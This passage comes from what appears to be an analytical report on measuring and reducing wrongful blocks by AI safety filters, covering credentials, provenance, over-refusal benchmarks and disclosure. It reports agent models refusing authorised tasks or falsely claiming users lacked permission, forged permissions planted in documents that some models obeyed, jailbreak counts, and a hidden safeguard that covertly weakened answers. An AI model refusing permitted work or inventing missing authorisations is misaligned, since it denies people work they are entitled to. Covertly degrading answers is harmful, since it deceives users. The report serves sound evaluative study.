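The filter that stopped Claude from writing out the GPLv3 didn't account for the permission to copy in the licence's opening lines. Content ID can't detect who has paid for a song or why someone is quoting it. Hate-speech filters often miss a person's reason for repeating an insult, even when the rest of the post gives that reason. The student defenders and Fable 5's penetration testers had permission that the model couldn't confirm. Fable 5's biology filter had all the facts it needed to assess a school exam question, but it lacked the facts it needed about a drug designer's purpose or employer.

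| Source of context | Cost | Ease of forgery | Case that shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finer reading of the content | Better rules and retraining, but nothing from the user | Hard if the content is harmless in itself, easier if an attacker splits up a project | School biology, standard licence texts |
| Surrounding text | More text to process, some of it private | Fairly easy, since an abuser can add a disapproving sentence | Quoted hate speech |
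| Attached records, such as licence tags and signed provenance data | Shared standards, signing tools and certificates | Easy without a signature, harder with one | Open-source code, music and film on YouTube |
| The user's own statement | Almost nothing | Very easy | Student cyber defenders |
| Verified identity | Document checks, delay, less privacy, exclusion of some honest users | Hard, though thieves can take over accounts | Fable 5's cybersecurity and biology programmes |
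| Review on appeal | Staff time, and usually a block in the meantime | Depends on the evidence the reviewer asks for | Content ID disputes, the wampum belt |

Reading the content more closely makes sense to try first, because it is the only one of these options that requires nothing from the user and is fairly hard to fake. An appeal lets users supply almost any fact, but only if they persist, and usually after the damage is done, so it is little use to a company whose network is under attack. Reviewers can also misread the content, as two did with the wampum belt.

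### Contextual integrity

To specify which facts matter, researchers often use contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of when a flow of information respects privacy. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists the theory's five parameters: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the "transmission principle", meaning the terms on which the information is passed. All five must fit the norms of the setting. For example, a laboratory may send a patient's test result to her doctor in confidence, but sending the same result to her employer would breach those norms.

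The theory applies fairly well to AI safeguards. If a model gives the same exploit to a hired tester and to a burglar, the type of information is the same, but the recipient and the terms differ. A filter that has only the text can classify the type of information but has to guess the recipient and the terms.

In *CASE-Bench*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues used the theory to write contexts for questions that look harmful, and found that context significantly changed people's judgments of whether an answer was safe. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* entry, the test paired each of 450 questions with one safe and one unsafe context, and about 21 people judged each combination. Seven AI models agreed with the majority 78% to 89% of the time. Sun and colleagues found notable disagreements in the safe contexts, particularly among commercial models. The models are old, but this doesn't affect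 the finding about people's judgments. The test gave the models the context as a fact, whereas a real service would often have only the user's word for it.

Contextual integrity doesn't supply the norms themselves. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) argues that people who apply the theory often reduce it to legal compliance or to protecting a fixed list of sensitive facts. Safeguards have the same problem. Nobody has settled whether it is appropriate to give an exploit to a competent freelance tester who has no accreditation, so each AI company decides for itself.

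### The blocking threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, given everything the safeguard has to go on. Let *W* be the cost of wrongly blocking a legitimate request and *M* the cost of missing a harmful one. Allowing the request has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *W*. The operator should therefore block when

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *W* / *M*.

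The left side is the odds of harm. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a wrong block, the operator should block a given kind of request unless legitimate ones outnumber harmful ones by at least 1,000 to 1.

Context matters only if it can move a request across that line. Otherwise, collecting it adds a burden without changing the decision. A question about natural selection in giraffes is safe no matter who asks it. Some requests are too dangerous to allow even for people with good credentials. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that the company's safeguards still block credential theft and malware deployment for defenders it has vetted.

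The right threshold for blocking can change. A good fallback model makes a wrong block less harmful, which justifies a stricter filter. A miss should count only for the harm that a block would have prevented, which is less when attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic applies this idea in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time would have rated as severe, but it would rate zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

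Companies also have a reason to set *W* too low, because the person they wrongly block bears most of the cost.

### A typed claim and a verified credential

Suppose an AI service receives 10,000 requests for help with breaking into a network, 9,900 from legitimate defenders and 100 from attackers. The odds are 99 to 1 in favour of a legitimate user. If the service requires odds of 1,000 to 1 before it helps, it should block every request.

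A new fact about the user changes the odds according to how much more common it is among defenders than among attackers:

new odds = old odds × (share of defenders with the fact / share of attackers with it).

Suppose that 60% of defenders and 50% of attackers say they have authorisation, while 60% of defenders and 1% of attackers hold a credential that the service has verified. With these invented figures, a verified credential distinguishes defenders from attackers much better than a claim of authorisation does.

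| Fact about the user | Defenders | Attackers | Odds of a legitimate user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,900 | 100 | 99 to 1 |
| Claims authorisation | 5,940 | 50 | about 119 to 1 |
| Makes no claim | 3,960 | 50 | about 79 to 1 |
| Holds a credential | 5,940 | 1 | 5,940 to 1 |
| Holds no credential | 3,960 | 99 | 40 to 1 |

A claim of authorisation hardly helps. It would change the decision only if the service's threshold lay between 79 and 119 to 1, and even then it might not work for long. Once attackers learned that the service accepted such claims, they would all make them. The odds that someone claiming authorisation was legitimate would then drop to about 59 to 1, lower than if the service had ignored such claims.

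Credential holders are well above the threshold for access, since the service would help 5,940 defenders for every attacker. But if about 6% of attackers had a credential, through theft or a false application, the ratio would fall to 990 to 1 and the service should block even verified users.

The 3,960 honest people without a credential stay blocked, so at this threshold they are no worse off than before. They could be worse off with a less dangerous task, for which the service might require odds of only 50 to 1 that a user is honest. If the service can't check credentials, it should let everyone through, because the overall odds are 99 to 1. Once it can check them, it should block everyone who lacks one, because the odds for that group are only 40 to 1.

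This is an improvement under the rule. If a miss does 50 times as much harm as a wrong block, the total harm falls from 5,000 units (100 misses) to 4,010 (one miss and 3,960 wrong blocks). But nearly all of the remaining harm falls on honest people who had access before and did nothing to lose it. A programme that loosens a filter for its members can therefore give the company a reason to tighten it for everyone else.

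### Signed records of where a file came from

A safeguard can also get context from a record attached to the content. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera or editing program attaches a digitally signed record of how it made or changed the file, and the signature lets software detect later changes. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, explains in *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026) that publishers can add their identity, the copyright and the permitted uses.

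A copyright filter could use camera signatures. If James Rhodes's camera had signed his video of himself playing Bach, Facebook would have had some evidence that the recording was new. Ordinary licence tags are less reliable because anybody can edit them. Someone can copy GPLv3 code into a project and label it MIT, which may be one reason GitHub finds the same fragment under conflicting licences.

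A signature protects the record from changes but doesn't make it true. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, point out that trusting the content still depends on trusting whoever signed it. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found that approved checking tools don't have to check whether a certificate has been revoked. A Nikon camera had signed an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one approved tool still reported the signature as valid, while another reported it as invalid. Golaszewski and colleagues also changed the location recorded in a photograph from a Google phone, and the tool they used to check it displayed the false location without a warning. They advise against relying on the standard yet for journalism or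 legal evidence.

Many legitimate files won't have a provenance record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots and most uploads strip the record, which it calls "evidence of provenance when present and silent when absent". *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that people can therefore evade the system by deleting the record, unless platforms treat a missing record as suspicious. IPTC hopes audiences will eventually treat a missing record as suspicious.

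This would create the same problem as the credentials. How much a missing record counts against a file depends on how many lawful files have one. If 1% of lawful uploads carried a valid record and no infringing ones did, lacking a record would lower the odds that an upload was lawful by only 1%. If 90% of lawful uploads carried one, lacking it would lower those odds tenfold. Wider adoption of the standard would therefore make things worse for people like Ulrich Kaiser, whose recordings from the early 1960s predate it by decades. Even a signed file can later fail the check. Golaszewski and colleagues describe an image from an Arizona government trial that passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, though the file hadn't changed.

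Signing also costs money. IPTC puts the price of a publisher's identity certificate at hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year, which a broadcaster can afford more easily than a pianist. Signing also does little for plain text. The standard now covers text, but Young and colleagues explain that the record needs a format that can hold it, such as a PDF. A licence in a plain text file is easier to recognise by comparing it with the licence's usual wording.

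### Whether models use the context they get

An AI agent often has to act on documents that other people wrote. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether giving an agent reliable context improves its decisions. It contains 135 pairs of office tasks in which the request stays the same and only one fact changes, either the user's permissions or the author of a document. One pair includes a memo with a request to send a client's contact list to a named colleague. The agent should send the list if a verified employee wrote the memo, and refuse if the author is an outsider whose identity the system couldn't confirm.

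The evaluation covered ten models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A pair counted as correct only if the model got both versions right.

| Context and enforcement | Both versions right | Unauthorised requests refused | Authorised requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 5.8% | 40% | 61.0% |
| Author labels and a list of permissions | 49.3% | 86% | 62.9% |
| The same, with a perfect block on unauthorised actions | 62.9% | 100% | 62.9% |

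The context made the models much better at refusing but hardly any better at helping. In 22% of a sample of 500 failures on authorised requests, the model refused because the material was sensitive, such as personnel data, and didn't mention permission. In another 12%, the model claimed that the user lacked an authorisation, though the system hadn't indicated this. The completion rate is slightly low because 15% of the failures with full context were tasks that ran out of turns, but excluding those raises it only to 66.7%.

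Even if a company verifies a defender's credentials perfectly, its model may still refuse because the subject sounds dangerous. An outside program that can stop the model from acting still can't make it do permitted work. The company therefore has to loosen the model or its filter as well as check the user.

More context didn't always help. On tasks where only the document's author mattered, adding the list of permissions to the author labels lowered the scores of six of the ten models, by up to 15.6 percentage points. When Siu and colleagues put forged labels or permissions inside documents, the models followed them in 25 of 300 runs. Six models never did, but DeepSeek V3.2 accepted nine of 15 forged permissions. A record of authority is therefore much safer if it is kept in a channel that users and outsiders can't write to and a separate program enforces it.

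Many systems don't use the context they already have. Siu and colleagues examined the code of four related open-source systems for running agents and found that none gave the model a stable identifier for the user or a list of what the user could do. One of them kept such an identifier internally but dropped it before calling the model.

Other researchers have tried making models check permissions explicitly. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) gave models databases with rules on which roles could read which tables. Adding a second step that checked each query against the rules made refusals more precise and let through fewer forbidden queries, but training the model on permissions balanced safety and usefulness better. In *Chain-of-Authorization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write out its reasoning about permissions before it answers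 or acts.

These methods suit a company that already has a list of who may do what, but an AI provider has no such list for the outside world. It can't look up whether a particular tester may attack a particular bank, so somebody has to establish whether the tester has permission before the model can reason about it.

### What it costs to collect context

Verification usually means giving up some privacy. Anthropic requires members of its cybersecurity programme to let it keep their data. An early application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations whose contracts prevent Anthropic from retaining any data. In one version of the programme's rules, Anthropic tells such customers to set up a separate workspace with retention switched on. That could be difficult for a security firm that has promised its own clients confidentiality.

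Some useful context is more personal than a job title. *Personalized Safety in LLMs* notes that the same answer can be safe for one person and risky for another, depending on their background. To adjust for this, a service would need information about its users' health or circumstances, and an AI agent with that information may then disclose it. In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues gave agents internal company information for office tasks and found that they disclosed things they should have withheld, with violation rates from 15.8% to 50.9%. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) found that models in simulated conversations shared private information with the people who needed it, but also with people who had no right to it.

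The checks also shut out some honest people. OpenAI says that individuals need a paid plan and a physical security key to join its trusted-access programme for cybersecurity, now called Daybreak, and that the programme doesn't accept anyone under 18 or operate in every region. Support staff can't overturn a rejection or explain the checks behind it.

*"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes how OpenAI's programme rejected a security researcher at a large company even though they had passed its identity check. Support could not escalate the case. Anthropic had approved the same researcher instantly. This is one person's account, and a software fault may have caused the rejection. OpenAI has acknowledged that a fault on its side led it to remove some verified users, who had to apply again with no guarantee of readmission.

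Nationality is an especially crude test, though the US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June relied on it. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that later that month OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the Trump administration had approved. OpenAI objected to this becoming the normal arrangement. Most honest defenders are not American, so foreign nationality is weak evidence of bad intent. An order based on nationality blocks a lot of legitimate work for each attacker it stops, and it does not stop American attackers.

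Stricter security against account theft also burdens legitimate users. OpenAI's physical keys make it harder to take over a verified account, but a defender who has lost every way of signing in must wait 48 hours to recover the account, even with a valid recovery key. For its GPT-6 Cyber model, OpenAI approves each organisation separately and accepts requests only from internet addresses on an agreed list. Even with these strict checks on who is asking, it also trained the model to be more cautious about what users intend, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026).

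### Better reading and missing facts

A safeguard needs no extra information to recognise that school biology, standard licence texts and most posts that quote hate speech to condemn it are legitimate. When it wrongly blocks them, the remedy is a more careful classifier or a better-trained model. *FalseReject* (2025), for instance, provides training examples in which a model identifies the safe and unsafe readings of an ambiguous question, then helps with the safe one. Asking users for identification would bring all the drawbacks of verification, and it isn't needed to fix these mistakes.

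Careful reading can also help with some dual-use requests, because a model can do more than comply or refuse. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 tasks, each written in benign, ambiguous and malicious versions. On the ambiguous versions, the models were much safer when they turned the request into a less risky task and gave concrete help with that. General answers about the original subject were not reliably safe, even without step-by-step instructions. A defender may be satisfied with help on the safer task. But the benchmark uses the wording as its evidence of intent, so an attacker who types the benign version will get the answer meant for a benign user.

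No such improvement would be enough for penetration testing, because the wording of a request doesn't show whether it should be granted. In an example OpenAI published, a user asks for a working exploit for a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declines and offers alternatives, such as a program that checks for vulnerable versions, but it writes the exploit for a verified defender. When the user then asks to try it on a live website, GPT-5.5 declines even for the verified defender. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which fewer customers can use, writes a program for attacking live sites and uses it to break into a local test service. The wording is the same each time, and OpenAI says it trained the Cyber model mainly to be more permissive, so the different answers come mostly from the level of access.

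Verifying a tester's identity isn't enough, because a qualified tester can still attack a website without its owner's permission. OpenAI says wider access will require more confidence about which systems users are targeting and whether the work is authorised. An AI company could check some of this by asking the tester's client to place a code on the site before a test, which is how website owners already prove to search engines that they control a site. Google could use the same check for Halas, who wanted Gemini to translate his own pages. The check wouldn't work for systems that aren't connected to the internet, and an attacker who had already taken over a site could pass it.

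## How to measure and report wrongly blocked uses

A company can't tell whether a revised filter or an identity check has helped honest users unless it counts the legitimate uses it still blocks. The result depends heavily on who judges whether each use is legitimate and what the company counts. Published figures often omit one of these details, so two rates that look comparable may measure different things.

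### Who decides what is legitimate

The easiest way to judge whether a block was wrong is to check it against the operator's own policy, but this leaves out legitimate uses that the policy blocks on purpose, as Fable 5 does with authorised penetration tests. To find out how much legitimate work it stops, a company would have to count those blocks too, for instance by running its public filter on requests from professionals it has already verified.

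Outside experts can judge a use without accepting the company's policy, but their time is expensive and one opinion may not be enough. An expert also can't tell from a transcript whether a bank agreed to a test without seeing the contract. Campbell and colleagues avoided this problem by using requests from a competition whose rules authorised everything.

A company with millions of sessions will usually have a language model do most of the grading. Anthropic did this in two tests of Fable 5.1. For the test of defensive coding, it used traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which was sensible because people who had learned that Fable blocked security questions may have stopped asking them. To measure blocks on searches for software flaws, Anthropic sampled traffic that its monitoring probes had picked out, so the sample excluded any search the probes missed.

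The grader has much the same evidence as the filter, so it may make the same mistakes. Suppose that 1,000 defensive sessions include 100 that look like attacks. The filter blocks 60 of those and 18 of the other 900, so the true block rate is 7.8%. If the grader misclassifies the 100 as attacks and excludes them, the company will measure a rate of 2%. Having experts regrade a few hundred sessions would reveal much of this error. Anthropic describes both tests but doesn't give the grader's error rate, and it shows the block rates only in charts.

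### Test questions, real traffic and appeals

Researchers often measure over-refusal with a fixed set of questions. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), and 200 similar ones that a model should refuse. For *OR-Bench* (2024), Cui, Chiang and colleagues had language models write 80,000 harmless questions of this kind, and set apart about 1,000 that even the best models tended to refuse.

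*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) pairs 500 expert-written attacks with harmless questions on similar subjects. On scales from 0 to 100, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14 for risk and 22 for over-refusal, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 78 for risk and almost 0 for over-refusal. Either developer could make its model look like the best in the test by publishing only one of the two scores. More recent tests cover harder cases, with OpenSafeIntent (2026) adding an ambiguous version of each task and xAI's test for Grok 4.6 using security work.

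These benchmarks let anyone compare models on the same questions. But most of the questions are short, whereas a real defender may paste in a long log full of an attacker's commands. Developers can also tune a model or filter to a public test. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, set their filter's thresholds partly by requiring that its refusal rate on OR-Bench be at most 5 percentage points above an unfiltered model's. A low over-refusal rate on OR-Bench would then be weak evidence of how the filter treats other questions.

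Testing on real traffic avoids this problem. Sharma and colleagues measured several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers on conversations from Claude.ai. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested a successor on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. They used a shadow deployment, in which a filter runs on live traffic but doesn't act on its decisions.

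| Filter | Sample | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype, against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Claude.ai traffic | about 44% |
| Improved 2025 version, same weapons | Claude.ai traffic | about 1.74% |
| Improved 2025 version, chemical weapons only | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 percentage points more than without the filter |
| 2026 successor | A month of queries to Sonnet 4.5 | 0.05% |

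Anthropic made the prototype very strict for a contest in which people tried to break it. The increase of 0.38 percentage points in the refusal rate amounts to about 19 conversations in 5,000, and Anthropic notes that it was not statistically significant. The sample was too small to rule out chance, so the filter may still have caused some extra refusals.

Traffic samples also have gaps. The 5,000 conversations came from people on Claude.ai's free and Pro plans, so they left out businesses that connect their own software to the model. No sample of current traffic includes people who gave up and stopped using the model. Real traffic also contains some harmful requests, so a raw refusal rate includes correct blocks as well as wrong ones, and someone has to separate them.

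Appeals can supply evidence that neither a benchmark nor a transcript contains, such as a licence or a contract. But they come only from people who know about the block and think it worth contesting, so YouTube's low dispute rate can't establish a low error rate. Appeals are even less informative for a chatbot, because users can usually reword a blocked question faster than they can complain about it.

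### How to recognise a refusal

When a separate filter blocks a request, it can record a code, which makes the block easy to count. A model trained to refuse does so in ordinary text, which someone has to recognise as a refusal. Researchers often search for phrases such as "I cannot", as Campbell and colleagues did with the student defenders.

*Look Before You Steer* and *Refusal Is Not Scored* both report checks on searching for stock phrases to count refusals. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), an independent judge reviewed 160 answers, half of them refusals. The phrase search found only 46 of the 80 refusals and wrongly flagged one other answer, so it would have given a refusal rate of 29% instead of 50%. Most of the refusals it missed declined without a stock phrase, for example by objecting that a request perpetuated a stereotype. The researchers had also altered the model's internal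 activations, which made some answers incoherent, so the search would probably do better on normal text.

*Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) shows the opposite error, where a search counts a substantive answer as a refusal. The researchers read all 67 answers that their search had flagged in one set and found that 63 were refusals. The other four were substantive answers about North Korea that contained a flagged phrase partway through. All 54 answers that opened with such a phrase were refusals, so the phrase's position is a useful clue. But the researchers checked only the flagged answers, which can't show how many refusals the search missed. A company should also have people read a sample of the unflagged answers.

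### Requests, conversations and sessions

A low rate per request can still interrupt a lot of work. If a filter wrongly blocks a share *f* of requests, and each block is independent of the others, the chance of at least one wrong block in a session of *n* requests is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If a filter has a 0.1% chance of wrongly blocking each request, it will interrupt 4.9% of 50-request sessions and 26% of 300-request sessions. An agent working alone can easily make 300 requests in a session. A company could therefore describe the same filter as blocking one request in 1,000 or as interrupting about one 300-request session in four.

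Blocks aren't independent. A biologist may get several in a row while a novelist gets none, and a blocked question that stays in the conversation can trigger the filter again. Because blocks cluster, they affect fewer sessions than the formula predicts, but each affected session has more of them. It is better to count interrupted sessions directly and report how long the sessions were. Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5, under 5% of sessions, did not include session lengths.

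Mixing units can also exaggerate an improvement. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. But the first figure comes from a sample of conversations and the second is a share of queries. If the average conversation has five queries, refusing 0.05% of queries could affect up to 0.25% of conversations, and the drop could be as small as about a third. The 2025 filter also covered only chemical weapons, while the new one covers biological, radiological and nuclear weapons too. Cunningham and colleagues give a fairer comparison. In their evaluation, the older design refused 0.073% of production queries, so the new system refuses about 32% fewer.

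For agents, the most useful measure may be the number of tasks finished. Kelly's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a blog post for a company that sells controls for agents, compares Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The gap of about five points should include tasks that failed because a weaker model took over as well as tasks that stopped altogether, and it may include some chance variation.

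### Small samples and wide intervals

A rate from a small sample should come with an interval. If a filter blocks a share *p* of *n* test requests, the limits of the Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. If researchers drew many random samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

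In the June probe of Fable 5, the filter blocked 43 of 120 exam questions, which gives an interval of about 28% to 45% for the true block rate. It blocked none of the 15 mathematics questions, but the true rate there could still be as high as 20%. It blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, for an interval of 80% to 100%, and 11 of 15 virology questions, for an interval of 48% to 89%. These two intervals overlap, but both lie well above the one for mathematics.

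A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for non-random selection or later changes to the filter. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* explains that the tester took the first 15 questions listed in each subject instead of choosing at random. It also warns that Anthropic could change the filter at any time without changing the model, as the company did in August.

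Counts of misses also need intervals. Cunningham and colleagues reported the refusal rates of four filter designs alongside the number of high-risk jailbreaks that hired testers found. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Production queries refused | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
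| Previous generation | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Final system, with an activation probe | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

A good report on a filter shows how much each design hinders honest users and how well it resists attack. The final system refuses more queries than either of the two intermediate designs, but it seems to resist attacks better, with 0.005 jailbreaks per 1,000 attack queries compared with 0.009 for each of the other two.

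But one jailbreak is a very small count. If jailbreaks turn up at random, a 95% interval for the final system runs from almost zero to 0.028 per 1,000, which includes the rates of all three other designs. The final system may well be the safest, but these counts alone can't establish that. It is also the cheapest to run and could be improved further.

### Averages that hide a blocked group

An average false-positive rate of 1% could mean that every user has one harmless request in 100 blocked, or that one user in 100 has all of them blocked. The chemical-weapons filter that raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points had a false-positive rate of 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, the set of exam questions used in the June probe, and 26% on GPQA's graduate-level chemistry questions. A chemist asking advanced questions would have been blocked far more often than the average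 user.

Security researchers had a similar experience with Fable 5, despite its low average. According to SC Media, Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force team, found that it rejected anything even loosely related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post.

Breaking results down by the kind of request can reveal differences between models with nearly equal totals. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how language models screened 200 biological sequences, half stand-ins for toxins and half harmless.

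| Model | Toxin stand-ins refused, of 100 | Harmless sequences refused, of 100 | All refused, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71 | 18 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57 | 37 | 94 |

Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 refused almost equally often overall, but Sonnet 5 refused twice as many harmless sequences. The task was to help with a safety check, so refusing to screen a toxin wasn't useful either. The refusals also distort the models' measured accuracy, because the researchers could calculate it only for the sequences each model agreed to screen, which was roughly half of them for each of these two models.

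Refusals can also vary with who the user appears to be. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers sent an older ChatGPT model more than 225,000 requests with different user biographies. The model refused requests for censored information more often when the biography described a younger, female or Asian American user, and even support for a particular football team changed its behaviour. The model is out of date, but the method still works, because if two requests differ only in the biography, any difference in the responses must come from the biography or from chance.

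A company can report rates of wrongly blocked requests by group without collecting sensitive personal data. It can sort requests by subject and kind of work, and use invented biographies to test for discrimination. It should choose the groups before it looks at the results, because some small group will have an extreme rate by chance.

### What "60% fewer" and "85% fewer" refer to

When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it told users of Claude Code to expect "around 60% fewer interventions per session" from its cybersecurity safeguards, according to the passage that Kelly quotes. Kelly also writes that the safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, and ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard’* uses that version. MacRumors (2026) combined the two, reporting that Claude Code users should see about 60% fewer false positives. (The similar figure for Fable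 5.2 in November is a separate comparison, with Fable 5.1.)

An intervention is any block, whether correct or mistaken. Fable 5.1 also allows searches for difficult flaws in source code, although Fable 5 was meant to block such searches. Allowing them reduces the number of interventions but not the number of false positives, because the earlier blocks were intended.

Suppose Fable 5 made 100 interventions in a set of sessions: 40 on flaw searches that its policy forbade, 40 on work that its policy allowed and 20 on attacks. If a new policy permits the searches and a new filter halves the wrong blocks, 40 interventions remain, 20 on allowed work and 20 on attacks. Interventions have fallen by 60%, but false positives under the old policy have fallen by only 50%. Honest users benefit from both changes, but to find out whether the filter itself has become more accurate, Anthropic would have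 to run both versions on the same traffic and judge them by the same policy.

The 85% figure for biology changed in a similar way. In August, Anthropic used it for all biology-related fallbacks in its testing, including any correct ones. When Fable 5.1 came out, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reported 85% fewer false positives on benign medical queries.

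An 85% cut in all fallbacks is different from an 85% cut in wrong fallbacks unless every original fallback was wrong. If 90 of 100 fallbacks were wrong and the filter still caught the ten real threats, an 85% cut in all fallbacks would leave five wrong ones, a 94% drop in wrong fallbacks. An 85% cut in wrong fallbacks would leave about 14 of them, and total fallbacks would drop by about 77%.

Readers may also count the improvement twice. Anthropic's system card says Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, so the September figure probably repeats the August one. Anyone who mistook it for a second 85% cut would conclude that biology blocks had fallen by nearly 98%.

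Anthropic's description of its 0.05% refusal rate changed in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues define it as a share of all production queries, while Anthropic's public summary calls it the refusal rate "on harmless queries". The smaller denominator hardly changes the rate, because nearly all queries are harmless. But the summary's wording implies that every refusal was a mistake, when some of the 500 queries refused per million may have been real attacks, a number that neither description gives.

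### A safeguard that users could not detect

Users can report a wrong block only if they know that it happened. Fable 5 launched in June with a safeguard against using it to develop advanced language models, which Anthropic designed to be invisible. According to the original system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, when Fable detected such a request, Anthropic would make the answer less effective, for instance by altering the user's prompt or steering the model's internal activations. Fable would not switch to another model.

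Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. That average is low, but if those organisations accounted for 0.1% of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened the responses to about 30% of their requests.

After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy within 48 hours. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that flagged requests would now switch visibly to Opus 4.8, and developers would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic also recorded the change in a revised system card. Willison welcomed the visibility but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

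Anthropic had argued that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. It said a hidden one could be narrower and would wrongly affect very few people. This is partly right, because an attacker who gets no signal will find it harder to learn where the boundary lies. But hiding the safeguard also removed the easiest way to check how many people it wrongly affected. A researcher who got a poor answer could not have told sabotage from an ordinary mistake, and an outside tester would have recorded the answer as a weakness of the model.

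A general warning is less useful to customers than notice of each block. OpenAI warned in September that the safeguards on its Astra model might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, even work that doesn't appear related to cybersecurity, as Kelly reports. OpenAI also said it expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended. The warning is candid, but customers can't use it to estimate how many jobs will fail.

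### Error rates under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires many online services to publish error rates for automated moderation. Services that carry or store users' content, except those run by small firms, must report at least once a year on how they moderate it. If they use automated tools, they must include indicators of the tools' accuracy and "possible rate of error". They must also report how many complaints they received and how many decisions they reversed.

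Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months, and must break the accuracy figures down by official EU language. This could reveal a filter that works well in German but badly in Maltese. A standard template, compulsory for data collected from July 2025, puts automated decisions, accuracy indicators, complaints and reversals in the same fields for every company. The largest platforms' first reports in this format cover the second half of 2025 and were due by the end of February 2026.

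A common format doesn't guarantee comparable numbers, because the Act itself doesn't define an error. One platform might have people check a random sample of removals, while another counts only the removals it reversed after a complaint. The second would look more accurate if users seldom complain. The Act also doesn't require platforms to report separate error rates for people who quote hate speech to condemn it, or expressly require them to report how much harmful material the software missed.

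Its rules on notice are stronger. A platform that removes a post or reduces its visibility must normally tell the user why and whether it used automated tools. It also can't let software alone decide a complaint. A social network that secretly made posts less visible, as Anthropic planned to secretly weaken answers, would probably break these rules.

The Act covers AI chatbots only partly, if at all. It defines content moderation as dealing with illegal or forbidden information that users provide. A chatbot's answer comes from the company's model, so refusing to write one doesn't clearly count as moderation. But users do provide the prompts, so one could argue that filtering prompts counts.

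Chatbots that search the web are more likely to fall under the rules for search engines. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold for the strictest duties. But even if those duties apply to search, they may not cover a refusal to analyse malware. If AI companies give their users comparable figures, they will mostly be doing so voluntarily.

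### A model disclosure

The table below is an example of what an AI company could publish about a cybersecurity filter. All its numbers are invented. The percentages in brackets are 95% Wilson intervals.

| | Permitted requests blocked | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
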